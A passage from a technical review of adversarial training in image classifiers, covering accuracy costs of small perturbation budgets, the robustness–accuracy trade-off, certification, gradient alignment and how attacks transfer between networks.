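| ℓ2 0.5 | 65.49 | 73.16 | 75.11 | 76.52 |
| ℓ2 1 | 62.32 | 70.43 | 73.41 | 75.51 |
| ℓ2 3 | 53.12 | 62.83 | 66.90 | 69.67 |
| ℓ2 5 | 45.59 | 56.13 | 60.94 | 65.20 |
| ℓ∞ 0.5/255 | 66.13 | 73.73 | 75.82 | – |
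| ℓ∞ 1/255 | 63.46 | 72.05 | 74.65 | – |
| ℓ∞ 2/255 | 59.63 | 69.10 | 72.35 | – |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 52.49 | 63.86 | 68.41 | – |
| ℓ∞ 8/255 | 42.11 | 54.53 | 60.82 | – |

Some of these differences are too small to mean anything. If a network's true accuracy is p, its measured accuracy on N test images has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/N)

An accuracy of 75.8% measured on 50,000 images has a standard error of 0.19 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two networks would be about 0.27 points if they were tested on separate images. Testing both on the same images reduces it, because they mostly misclassify the same images. If exactly one of the two networks is right on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/50,000), or 0.14 points. Retraining a network with a different random seed would also change its accuracy slightly, so differences under about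 half a point are weak evidence of a real difference.

By this standard, the 0.21 points that ResNet-50 loses at ℓ2 0.05 could be chance, but the 1.02 points it loses at 0.1 and the 2.64 at 0.5 are real. The double-width network is slightly more accurate when trained at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 than with standard training. These three results aren't independent evidence that a tiny budget helps, because all three comparisons use the same standard network. If that network came out slightly less accurate than usual by chance, all three gains are illusory.

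Small budgets seem to reduce accuracy only slightly mainly because they are small, rather than because they fall in a safe zone where robustness causes no loss. Between any two neighbouring budgets from 0.1 to 5 in the table, ResNet-50 loses 3.3 to 5.5 points of accuracy per unit of ℓ2 budget. At 4 points per unit, a budget of 0.05 would reduce accuracy by 0.2 points, which is almost exactly the measured loss.

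Wider networks lose less accuracy. With training against ℓ2 perturbations of size 1, the loss is 7.5 points for ResNet-18, 5.4 for ResNet-50, 3.6 for the double-width network and 2.4 for the widest. At size 0.5, the widest network is more accurate than a ResNet-50 with standard training. A developer with enough compute can thus offset the lost accuracy by using a larger network, although the larger network would be more accurate still with standard training.

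Comparisons across papers are much less reliable than comparisons within this table. MadryLab's *robustness*, a Python library from MIT, includes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Its clean accuracy is 57.90%, about 5 points below that of the network Salman and colleagues trained with the same budget, even though the two groups' standard networks differ by only 0.3 points. *Bag of tricks for adversarial training* found that small differences in settings such as weight decay could also change robust accuracy by 5 points on CIFAR-10. Training with a small budget often lowers clean accuracy by less than that, so measuring the loss requires comparing networks trained with the same recipe.

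### What a small budget protects against

Aggarwal and colleagues trained the same wide residual network on CIFAR-10 at several ℓ∞ budgets and attacked each version with ten-step PGD:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.88% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 90.95% | 34.33% | 4.53% |
| 2/255 | 90.88% | 50.76% | 14.41% |
| 4/255 | 89.79% | 61.28% | 27.30% |
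| 8/255 | 87.25% | 73.99% | 47.37% |

The network trained at 1/255 classified seven more of the 10,000 clean images correctly than the standard one, a difference well within chance. It also resisted about a third of the attacks at 4/255, four times its training budget. Raising the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 increased accuracy against attacks at 4/255 by another 12.7 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. Against attacks at 8/255, training at small budgets helps little, and most of the protection comes from training at 4/255 and above.

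These robust accuracies are probably too high, because ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack. Adding more steps may not lower them much. When MadryLab tested its own CIFAR-10 networks with 20 and 100 steps, the results for the adversarially trained ones differed by at most about half a point. A different kind of attack can lower accuracy more. On PathMNIST's microscope images, Teymourian and colleagues measured 45.56% for their method under ten-step PGD but 35.54% under AutoAttack. The 34.33% in the table is therefore best read as an upper limit, and the true value of the 4.53% could be close to zero.

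Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran AutoAttack at small budgets as well as large ones. They trained every network five times and averaged the results. For their wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, they found:

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.55% | 37.51% | 5.62% | 0.03% | 0.00% |
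| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 83.85% | 80.07% | 75.96% | 66.31% | 45.52% |

A standard network withstands more than a third of the attacks at 1/255 on these small images. On photographs of birds at 224 by 224 pixels, a standard ResNet-50 kept only 0.15% accuracy under attacks of the same size. A test at 1/255 is therefore much harsher at ImageNet resolution, where the attacker can change far more pixel values.

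In a test of whether people can see the perturbations, 330 participants looked at bird photographs, some clean and some perturbed, and said which were which. They recognised perturbed images more than 80% of the time at 8/255 and more than half the time at 4/255, but did poorly with smaller perturbations. They knew what to look for and had seen examples, so someone not expecting an attack would probably notice less. A slightly robust network resists small perturbations best, and these are also the ones a human reviewer is most likely to miss.

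### Slight and full robustness under the same attack

Training at a larger budget does not always give more protection. MadryLab trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 at four ℓ2 budgets and tested each network against attacks below, at and above its training budget. The figures for attacked images come from 100-step PGD.

| Attack budget | Trained at 0 | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
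| 0 | 95.25% | 92.77% | 90.83% | 81.62% |
| 0.25 | 7.34% | 81.19% | 82.31% | 75.53% |
| 0.5 | 0.14% | 62.13% | 70.11% | 68.61% |
| 1 | 0.00% | 20.66% | 40.22% | 52.61% |
| 2 | 0.00% | 0.46% | 4.97% | 18.05% |

Against an attack of size 0.25, the network trained at 0.25 is almost 6 points more accurate than the one trained at 1. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) explains the gap by separating the images a network already got wrong when clean from those it got wrong because the attack changed its answer. The network trained at 0.25 got 7.2% of the clean images wrong, and the attack flipped its answer on another 11.6%. The network trained at 1 was more stable, with only 6.1% flipped by the attack, but it had already got 18.4% of the clean images wrong.

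Smaller attacks change fewer of a network's answers, so its accuracy on clean images matters more. The largest training budget is therefore not always the best one for a given attack. The best budget can still be somewhat larger than the attack, since the network trained at 0.5 does slightly better against attacks of size 0.25 than the one trained at 0.25.

Full robustness is more useful when the attack could be larger than expected. At an attack budget of 1, the network trained at 0.25 has 20.66% accuracy, while the one trained at 1 has 52.61%. Even these "small" budgets are large for CIFAR-10, where the benchmark is 0.5. A network trained at 0.05 would fall further behind the one trained at 1.

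Results with strong attacks are scarce for ImageNet networks trained at small budgets, because benchmarks concentrate on ℓ∞ 4/255. The available figures allow a rough comparison under attacks of size ℓ2 0.5, where MadryLab's standard ResNet-50 has 2.98% accuracy and its network trained at ℓ2 3 has 54.42%. The ResNet-50 that Salman and colleagues trained at ℓ2 0.5 has 73.16% accuracy on clean images, so it would beat 54.42% if the attack lowered its accuracy by less than 18.7 points. That seems likely, because MadryLab's network loses 22.8 points at its own training budget of 3, and a network trained and attacked at a sixth of that budget should lose less. This is an inference, but the weights are public, so anyone with a graphics card could test it.

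### Why robustness costs accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues explain the trade-off using a model with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, each shifted towards the label by η on average. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can reduce that shift to η − ε. The weak features remain useful while ε is below η and become useless at ε = η. At ε = 2η, they favour the wrong label as strongly as they originally favoured the right one.

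Take 10,000 weak inputs with η = 0.03, as before. The best classifier for any budget below η combines the strong input with the average of the weak ones, and gives the average less say as the budget grows. With no attack, it overrules the strong input when the average points the other way by more than about 0.005. For a budget of 0.02, it requires about 0.015. At 0.03 and above, it ignores the weak inputs. The accuracy of these classifiers follows from the normal distribution:

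| Best classifier for | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.02 | Accuracy at ε = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 (standard) | 99.9% | 92.0% | 0.6% |
| ε = 0.02 (slightly robust) | 99.7% | 96.0% | 6.0% |
| ε = 0.06 (fully robust) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The slightly robust classifier is the best of the three against the small attack and loses only 0.2 points of clean accuracy. It fails against the large attack because it still relies on inputs that such an attack can reverse.

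No cleverer classifier could avoid this failure. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean error is at most δ, its robust accuracy at a budget of 2η or more is at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

where p is the reliability of the strong input. For p = 0.95, the limit is 19δ. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

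The proof uses the 5% of clean images in which the strong input is wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of all images, so it must get at least four fifths of these unusual images right by following the weak inputs instead of the strong one. If an attacker reverses the weak inputs in an ordinary image, where the strong input is right, the result looks exactly like an unusual image with the opposite label. The classifier follows the weak inputs again and gives the wrong answer at least four fifths of the time. It is right on at most a fifth of the ordinary images, which are 95% of the total, so its accuracy on them contributes at most 19%. The slightly robust classifier in the table has a clean error of 0.32%, which lowers the limit to about 6.1%, almost exactly its 6.0% accuracy at the large budget.

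All the weak inputs in this model have the same η, so they stop being useful at the same budget. In photographs, patterns presumably vary in strength, so each increase in the budget would make a few more of them useless. This would explain why ResNet-50 loses accuracy steadily instead of all at once. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar effect in a linear classifier that tells handwritten fives from sevens. Adversarial training gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was below a threshold. Standard training also produced a robust classifier when it used only the strongly correlated pixels. Adding weakly correlated pixels then raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

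The same mechanism appears to operate in medical imaging. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks trained only on non-robust features performed well above chance, and that adversarial training at 8/255 gave slightly lower clean accuracy than training at 4/255.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

The theorem assumes that no robust pattern predicts the label perfectly. If p were 1, the classifier could use the strong input alone and have no errors of either kind. People seem to recognise objects accurately and robustly, which suggests that photographs contain robust patterns that predict the label perfectly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people do worse than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks exploit fragile patterns that people ignore. They add that even when a perfect robust classifier exists, a network may rely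 on fragile patterns and so lose accuracy under adversarial training.

Clarysse and colleagues give an example in which a lack of data causes the trade-off. In their model, the first input always determines the label and the others are noise, so a classifier that uses only the first input is always right, even under attack. Yet when there were fewer training examples than inputs, adversarial training increased both the clean error and the robust error. The attack moved each example's first input towards the boundary between the classes, which made that input look less informative. With so few examples, the noise could also separate the classes by chance, and the classifier relied more on the noise.

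This shows that a trade-off seen in practice does not have to come from the images themselves. But the attack in the model targets the one informative input, and the matching experiments on photographs used visible changes such as black squares. The result may not explain the losses on ImageNet, which has over a million training images. Tsipras and colleagues found the reverse with ordinary perturbations. On small sets of handwritten digits, adversarial training improved clean accuracy, and the advantage disappeared as they added data.

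Redgrave and Czajka attribute another objection to Stutz and colleagues, that the conflict depends on the kind of perturbation. Some perturbed images still belong to the set of natural images while others fall outside it, and the two kinds may affect accuracy differently.

Some of the lost accuracy is also due to the training method. Using the same budget for every image lowers accuracy unnecessarily if some images are closer to another class than others. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gave each ImageNet image its own budget. Compared with a fixed budget of 16/255, this raised clean accuracy by more than 10 points and improved robustness to small attacks, but it lowered accuracy against attacks at 16/255 by 13 points. Redgrave and Czajka instead left the most informative pixels of each training image unperturbed. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose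 from 83.85% to 86.07%, while accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 45.52% to 36.50%. A ResNet-18 improved on both measures, but its accuracy at 8/255 after ordinary adversarial training was unusually low, at 28.40%, which left plenty of room for improvement.

The best argument against a fixed trade-off is the progress since 2017, when the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained had 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under PGD at 8/255. Bunzel lists a much larger network with 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a stronger test. Clean and robust accuracy rose together, so much of the early loss of clean accuracy was avoidable. But robust networks still generally have lower clean accuracy than standard ones. Of the 184 robust networks that Bunzel could match to a standard one of the same or a similar architecture, only two had higher clean accuracy than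 their match, each by about 0.4 points. Both the theorem, which describes what could happen in principle, and these comparisons, which describe what training achieves now, show a small loss of accuracy when the allowed perturbation is small.

### Certificates at small radii

AutoAttack can show that a network fails, but when it finds no successful perturbation, one may still exist. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 allows five 8-bit levels for each of the 3,072 values in most images, which gives about 10 to the power of 2,147 possible images, too many for any attack to try. A certificate is a proof that none of them changes the network's answer. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that are correctly classified and have such a proof, is a lower limit on true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper limit.

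Interval bound propagation is one way to get a certificate. It starts with the range of values each pixel could take and computes the range of every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the image is certified. The method is fast, but the ranges it computes tend to be too wide because it treats each unit's range as independent of the others. Suppose two units both output x, and the margin is the first minus the second plus 0.1. The margin is 0.1 whatever x is. But if x can vary by ε either way, the method computes a range from 0.1 − 2ε to 0.1 + 2ε. It can certify the answer at ε = 0.02, where the lower end is 0.06, but not at ε = 0.1, where the lower end is −0.1.

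Errors of this kind build up over many layers and grow with the radius, so certificates are most practical at small radii. Wong and colleagues, in their work on Wasserstein attacks, list tighter methods, such as mixed-integer programming, as well as methods that train the network to be easy to certify. Such training can greatly reduce accuracy. The certifiably trained CIFAR-10 network they tested in 2019 had a clean accuracy of 66%, compared with 94.7% for a standard one. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so this network's certified accuracy could be at most 66% at any radius.

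Randomised smoothing can also certify robustness to ℓ∞ perturbations of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. These perturbations have an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.43, so an ℓ2 certificate of that radius is enough. With noise of σ = 0.25, the network must give the same answer on about 96% of noisy copies. On ImageNet, the corresponding ℓ2 radius is 3.04, more than 12 times σ, and no realistic number of noisy copies would be enough to certify it.

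A certificate covers only the perturbations in its definition. Wong and colleagues also attacked their networks by moving brightness between neighbouring pixels, which can be a tiny change to the picture but a large one in the ℓ∞ norm. Moving up to 10% of an image's total brightness by one pixel cut the standard network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. It cut the certifiably trained network's accuracy only from 66% to 61%, even though the certificate did not cover this attack.

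## Input gradients that resemble the image

Adversarial training changes a network's input gradients as well as its accuracy. A researcher can draw an input gradient as a picture called a saliency map, for instance by taking the largest absolute entry across the three colour channels at each pixel. Bright points mark the pixels that affect the result most. A standard network's map looks like noise, even when the network classifies the image correctly, whereas a fully robust network's map traces the object. Tsipras and colleagues first reported this difference in 2018. They reasoned that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them should rely more on patterns that people also see.

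Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues correlated the logarithm of the saliency map with the logarithm of edge strength (how sharply the image changes at each point) on 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The average correlation was −0.45 for a standard Swin-B and +0.56 for one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 4/255. The standard network's gradient therefore tends to be stronger in flat regions, while the robust network's tends to be stronger along edges.

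A second effect appears when an image is changed a long way along the gradient, as in a targeted attack that allows large changes. The image starts to look like the target class if the network is robust, but only becomes grainy if the network is standard. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, called this effect perceptually aligned gradients and also found it under randomised smoothing, so it does not depend on adversarial training. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, say a network has such gradients if changing an image to raise a class's probability produces features that people associate with that class. Other researchers use the term for gradients that trace the object. The two effects need not occur together, since a gradient could outline a dog without showing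 how to turn it into a cat.

### Alignment at 1/255

Aggarwal and colleagues compared standard and adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with ℓ∞ training budgets of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The standard networks' input gradients looked noisy, but those of all the adversarially trained networks resembled the image. A 50-step PGD attack at 32/255 on the standard networks added what looked like random noise. On the adversarially trained networks, the same attack often made the image look like another class, turning a cat into a dog, a frog into a deer and a truck into a car. Even the CIFAR-10 network trained at 1/255 had gradients that resembled the image, although attacks at 8/255 fool it on more than 95% of images.

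They judged all this by eye from a handful of example images and did not count how often it happened. They also trained no models with budgets between 0 and 1/255, so alignment could begin at a smaller budget. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 1/255 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.22, several times the budgets at which Springer and colleagues found the greatest overlap in representations.

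### On and off the data manifold

Srinivas and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Almost every random list of pixel values looks like static, so natural images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. They assume that natural images lie on a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Near any one image, the surface is nearly flat, and the flat space that touches it there is called the tangent space. An on-manifold perturbation lies within the tangent space and might slightly change an object's shape or lighting, while an off-manifold perturbation is perpendicular to it and might add faint static.

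The gradient g of a class score s splits in the same way into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part, g_off. Let u be random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and u_off its off-manifold part. Two ratios then describe the network near an image x:

ρ₁ = E[(s(x + u_off) − s(x))²] / E[(s(x + u) − s(x))²]

ρ₂ = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

The first ratio is small if the network is robust to off-manifold noise relative to noise in general, and the second is small if the gradient lies almost within the tangent space. According to the theorem, the two ratios become equal as σ approaches zero. For small noise, s(x + u) − s(x) is approximately g · u, and the average of its square is σ²‖g‖². The same calculation for u_off gives σ²‖g_off‖², so σ² cancels in the first ratio.

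For example, if an image has two pixel values and the manifold runs along the first, a gradient of (3, 4) has 16/25, or 64%, of its squared length off the manifold. If training changes the gradient to (3, 1), the share falls to 10%. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the estimated tangent space had 128 dimensions out of 3,072, so a gradient pointing in a random direction would have about 96% of its squared length off the manifold.

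The theorem applies to any smooth function, regardless of how it was obtained, so it does not explain why robust training would shrink the off-manifold part. The paper gives an informal argument for this. Because the on-manifold and off-manifold parts are perpendicular, a penalty on the squared gradient is the sum of a penalty on each. The network needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell the training images apart, but it can lose off-manifold sensitivity without classifying them any worse. A weak penalty should therefore mainly reduce the off-manifold part, which would explain why alignment appears at small perturbation budgets with little loss of accuracy.

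This argument is hard to reconcile with useful non-robust features. If faint patterns help predict the labels of clean images, they vary among natural images and belong to the true manifold, so a classifier that ignores them should be less accurate. Srinivas and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and reconstructs it. An autoencoder that keeps only 128 numbers per image probably discards many faint patterns, which the experiments would then count as off-manifold.

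A gradient that lies on the data manifold may still not look meaningful, because natural changes to the background also lie on the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues therefore separate the signal, the part of an image that carries information about the label, from the distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradients of the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier, lie on the signal manifold, and they propose that gradients look aligned exactly when they lie on this manifold. In a test, they placed an irrelevant letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit. The standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for the robust network.

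### LPIPS and the three regimes

To measure alignment without relying on their own eyes, Srinivas and colleagues needed a reference gradient. The Bayes optimal classifier's would be ideal, but nobody has that classifier. They used a diffusion model instead, an image generator trained to remove noise. If D(x, σ) is the model's denoised version of image x at noise level σ, then

(D(x, σ) − x) / σ²

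estimates the direction in which images become more probable. Statisticians call this direction the score, which is unrelated to a classifier's class scores.

They compared each network's gradient with this direction using LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures are from their activations in AlexNet. LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity fairly well, but this measurement reflects human perception only indirectly, because one network supplies the reference and another makes the comparison.

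For the CIFAR-10 networks they had trained with gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and PGD, similarity to the reference rose gradually with the strength of training, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. They combined this result with the networks' sensitivity to on- and off-manifold noise to define three regimes:

| Regime | Off-manifold sensitivity | On-manifold sensitivity | Accuracy | Gradients |
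|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Falling, but still above on-manifold | Roughly constant | High | Mostly noise |
| Bayes-aligned | Below on-manifold | Roughly constant | Still high | Most aligned |
| Excessive | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Less aligned |

They conclude that robustness benchmarks should not demand more robustness than the Bayes optimal classifier has.

The ImageNet results fit this scheme less well. On images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, alignment rose and then declined in very robust networks, as on CIFAR-10. On full-size images, tested with the ResNet-18s that Salman and colleagues had released, alignment only rose. A peak could lie beyond the largest released ℓ2 budget, which is 5, but alignment kept rising up to that budget even as clean accuracy fell by 24 points. The reference was also coarse, because the diffusion model worked only on shrunken copies of the images,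 so it could favour networks whose gradients contain little fine detail.

### Whether slight robustness is enough

Aggarwal and colleagues, judging by eye, found that a network trained at 1/255 has aligned gradients. The LPIPS results suggest that alignment develops gradually, and that on full-size ImageNet a slightly robust network's gradients are less aligned than a fully robust one's.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested perturbed images on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They trained ResNet-50s at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10 and used each network to alter photographs of animals towards other categories. Online participants saw each altered image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories. At a perturbation size of 30, or about 20 grey levels per pixel value if spread evenly, participants chose the intended category about 60% of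 the time for images made with the networks trained at 3 and 10, compared with 11% expected from guessing.

They also estimated how large a perturbation had to be before people chose the intended category more than 10% of the time:

| Source of the perturbation | ℓ2 size needed |
|---|---|
| Network trained at ℓ2 3 | 9 |
| Network trained at ℓ2 10 | 11 |
| Blending in a photograph of the target category | 47 |
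| Network trained at ℓ2 1 | 196 |
| Standard network | Never reached |

The figure of 196 must be an extrapolation, because the largest perturbation in the study was 50. It also exceeds the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is about 130. The network at the top of the slightly robust range therefore had almost no targeted effect on people, and simple blending worked better.

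This is consistent with the outlines that Aggarwal and colleagues saw. Tracing an object requires a clean gradient only at the original image, but turning it into something else requires gradients that stay aligned along the whole path. A perturbation of 30 is 10 times the training budget of the ℓ2 3 network but 30 times that of the ℓ2 1 network. Aggarwal and colleagues turned small images into other classes with networks trained at low budgets, but they judged the results themselves and knew what the originals were. On ImageNet, then, a slightly robust network seems to have aligned gradients, but less so than a network trained at ℓ2 3.

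Measures of sparsity, the degree to which a few pixels dominate the gradient, give an answer that depends on the training norm. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, found that small ℓ∞ budgets left accuracy close to that of standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but made the gradients much smaller and moved more of their entries close to zero. Counting small entries partly measures the gradient's overall size, since halving every entry also raises the count. They therefore also used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores size:

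(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

Here d is the number of entries. The result is 0 if all entries have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is non-zero. Hoyer sparsity rose with the ℓ∞ budget, but under ℓ2 training it hardly changed, falling slightly as the budget grew.

The dual norms explain the difference. The gradients (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have an ℓ2 norm of 5, so ℓ2 training penalises them equally. Their ℓ1 norms are 7 and 5, so ℓ∞ training penalises the second less. The second is also sparser, with a Hoyer sparsity of 1 compared with 0.03 for the first.

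Lunk and colleagues also proved that when many classifiers are equally accurate, training with a tiny budget selects one with low complexity and a small average gradient, measured in the dual norm. Standard training does not select for these properties and may produce a classifier with noisy gradients. The proof covers two-layer ReLU networks and a close variant of adversarial training. It also requires the numbers of neurons and training images to grow as the budget shrinks toward zero, so it does not imply that an arbitrarily small budget makes the gradients less noisy on a fixed dataset.

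*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) found almost no gain in sparsity from training at 1/255. It measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels dominate. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the index rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. But the training recipe may explain the small gain, because the attack's step size was twice the budget and clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 70.8%, far more than is normal for such a small budget.

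*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives the most reason for scepticism. It compares the main directions of variation among natural images with those among the inputs a network confidently assigns to a class. The overlap was at chance level for standard networks and only slightly above it for the most robust ones. Many of the inputs a network confidently classifies may look nothing like photographs, so a network can have clean gradients at real images and still show little overlap.

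### From aligned gradients to robustness

Ganz and colleagues tested the converse, whether training a network to have aligned gradients makes it robust. They used only clean images and minimised

L(θ, x, y) + λ · Σ (1 − cos(gₜ, rₜ))

where the sum runs over all classes t, gₜ is the gradient of the score for class t, and rₜ is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. For rₜ, they tried simple choices, such as the direction from the image to the average of all training images in the class. They also derived directions from a diffusion model, by subtracting its general score from its score for the class. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 gave these results under AutoAttack:

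| Training | Clean accuracy | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned with a diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 0.5 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |

Raising λ improved both alignment and robustness. But aligning the gradients with the class averages, which are blurry images, provided most of the protection against ℓ2 attacks, so close resemblance to a real object does not seem necessary. Both versions lost more clean accuracy than adversarial training did, so the method is a poor substitute for training against small perturbations.

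Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report that the approach gave only small benefits on Tiny ImageNet. On full ImageNet, they instead trained a Swin-B to align its class gradients with the edges in each image. It reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Adversarial training reached 56.16% under the same attack. The edge-aligned network's saliency maps matched the edges better than the adversarially trained network's, with a correlation of +0.61, yet it was much less robust. Alignment therefore helps but does not determine robustness. Cosine similarity also ignores the gradient's length, which affects robustness and may have changed as a side effect.

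### Gradients as explanations

The input gradient describes only how the network's output responds to tiny changes in the input, so a clean saliency map does not necessarily explain the network's answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attacks that drastically alter a ReLU network's saliency map with a nearly invisible perturbation that hardly changes the prediction. These attacks exploit the jumps in the gradient between the network's linear pieces.

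*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites earlier work by Srinivas and Fleuret showing that the gradients of a standard classifier can even change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves the class probabilities unchanged but adds that function's gradient to every score's gradient. *Correcting Flows* uses a robust classifier to guide image generation, on the grounds that adversarial training constrains the gradients. However, adversarial training constrains the gradient of the loss, and the added function changes only the gradients of the class scores, so the same change is possible in a robust classifier.

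Adversarial training also makes saliency maps less stable relative to the network's output. Bhusal and colleagues found that when they added noise to an image, adversarial training made the maps change less overall, but more relative to the change in output. On CIFAR-10, their measure of this relative instability rose from 2.33 to 2.55. Blurring the activations in an early layer during training reduced it on all three of their datasets, though only marginally on CIFAR-10, and 65 participants found the resulting maps more trustworthy. They trained the CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, about 26/255, so the size of the effect at small budgets is unknown.

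*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the aligned gradients of robust networks to find realistic changes to an image that would alter a classifier's answer. The changed image shows a user what the classifier responds to, which a map of important pixels cannot do. Aligned gradients can also help an attacker reconstruct private training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) cites evidence that networks become more vulnerable to such reconstruction when their loss gradients lie closer to the data manifold.

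## Why attacks on slightly robust networks carry over to other networks

An adversarial image made on one network, the source, often fools another, the destination. Researchers call this attack transfer. It is a security risk because an attacker can make images on their own network and use them against a service whose weights they have never seen. It is also evidence about what networks learn, since a perturbation designed for one network can work on another only if both respond to some of the same changes.

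Untargeted attacks transfer fairly often. Targeted attacks transfer much less often because the destination network has to give one particular wrong label. Slight robustness in the source network improves transfer most for targeted attacks.

### Targeted attacks on ImageNet

Springer and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, and gave each a random wrong class as its target. They used ResNet-50s released by Salman and colleagues to make the adversarial images, with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. They counted how often other networks, all with standard training, gave the target label. Between runs, they changed only the ℓ2 limit on the perturbations used to train the source ResNet-50.

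| Destination | Source budget 0 | Source budget 0.1 | Source budget 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| Xception | 45.9% | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 53.6% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The first five destination networks are convolutional. ViT and CLIP are transformers, and CLIP was trained to match images with captions instead of class labels. Training ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.1 lowered its clean accuracy by only about a point, but it nearly doubled the attacks' success rate on VGG16 and raised it from almost nothing to a third on ViT. A similar architecture did not guarantee transfer, since attacks made on the standard ResNet-50 fooled its close relative ResNet-50 v2 less often than they fooled VGG16.

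With 1,000 images, the difference between 33.4% and 36.0% on ViT could be chance, but the rise from 11.2% to 26.7% on CLIP is far too large to be. So the best source budget seems to be higher for CLIP than for the convolutional networks, where success peaked at a budget of about 0.1.

The best budget also depends on the attack. The figures above, which peak at a budget of 0.1, come from an attack that maximises the target class's raw score. When Springer and colleagues used cross-entropy loss instead, the source trained with a budget of 1 beat the one trained with 0.1 on eight of ten destination networks, including VGG16, where the success rates were 69.3% and 59.4%.

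The results were different when the destinations were fully robust, trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Images made on the standard source hardly transferred to them, even though the 16/255 limit allows perturbations much larger than the ones these networks trained against. Success rose substantially as the source became more robust. The best source for attacking a fully robust destination is therefore more robust than the best source for attacking a standard one.

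### The representation test

A targeted attack could succeed by changing most of the destination network's features or only a few especially sensitive ones. To tell these cases apart, Springer and colleagues ran the representation test used to set the limits of the slightly robust range. They altered each photograph to make its representation in the source network match that of a target. They used 10 targets and 990 starting photographs, all from different classes, and again kept the perturbations within 16/255. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the destination network's representations of the altered photographs and their targets, over all 9,900 pairs.

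| Destination | Source budget 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.584 |
| Xception | 0.462 | 0.594 | 0.543 | 0.404 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.085 | 0.237 | 0.202 | 0.074 |
| ViT | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.203 | 0.086 |
| CLIP | 0.529 | 0.585 | 0.613 | 0.566 |

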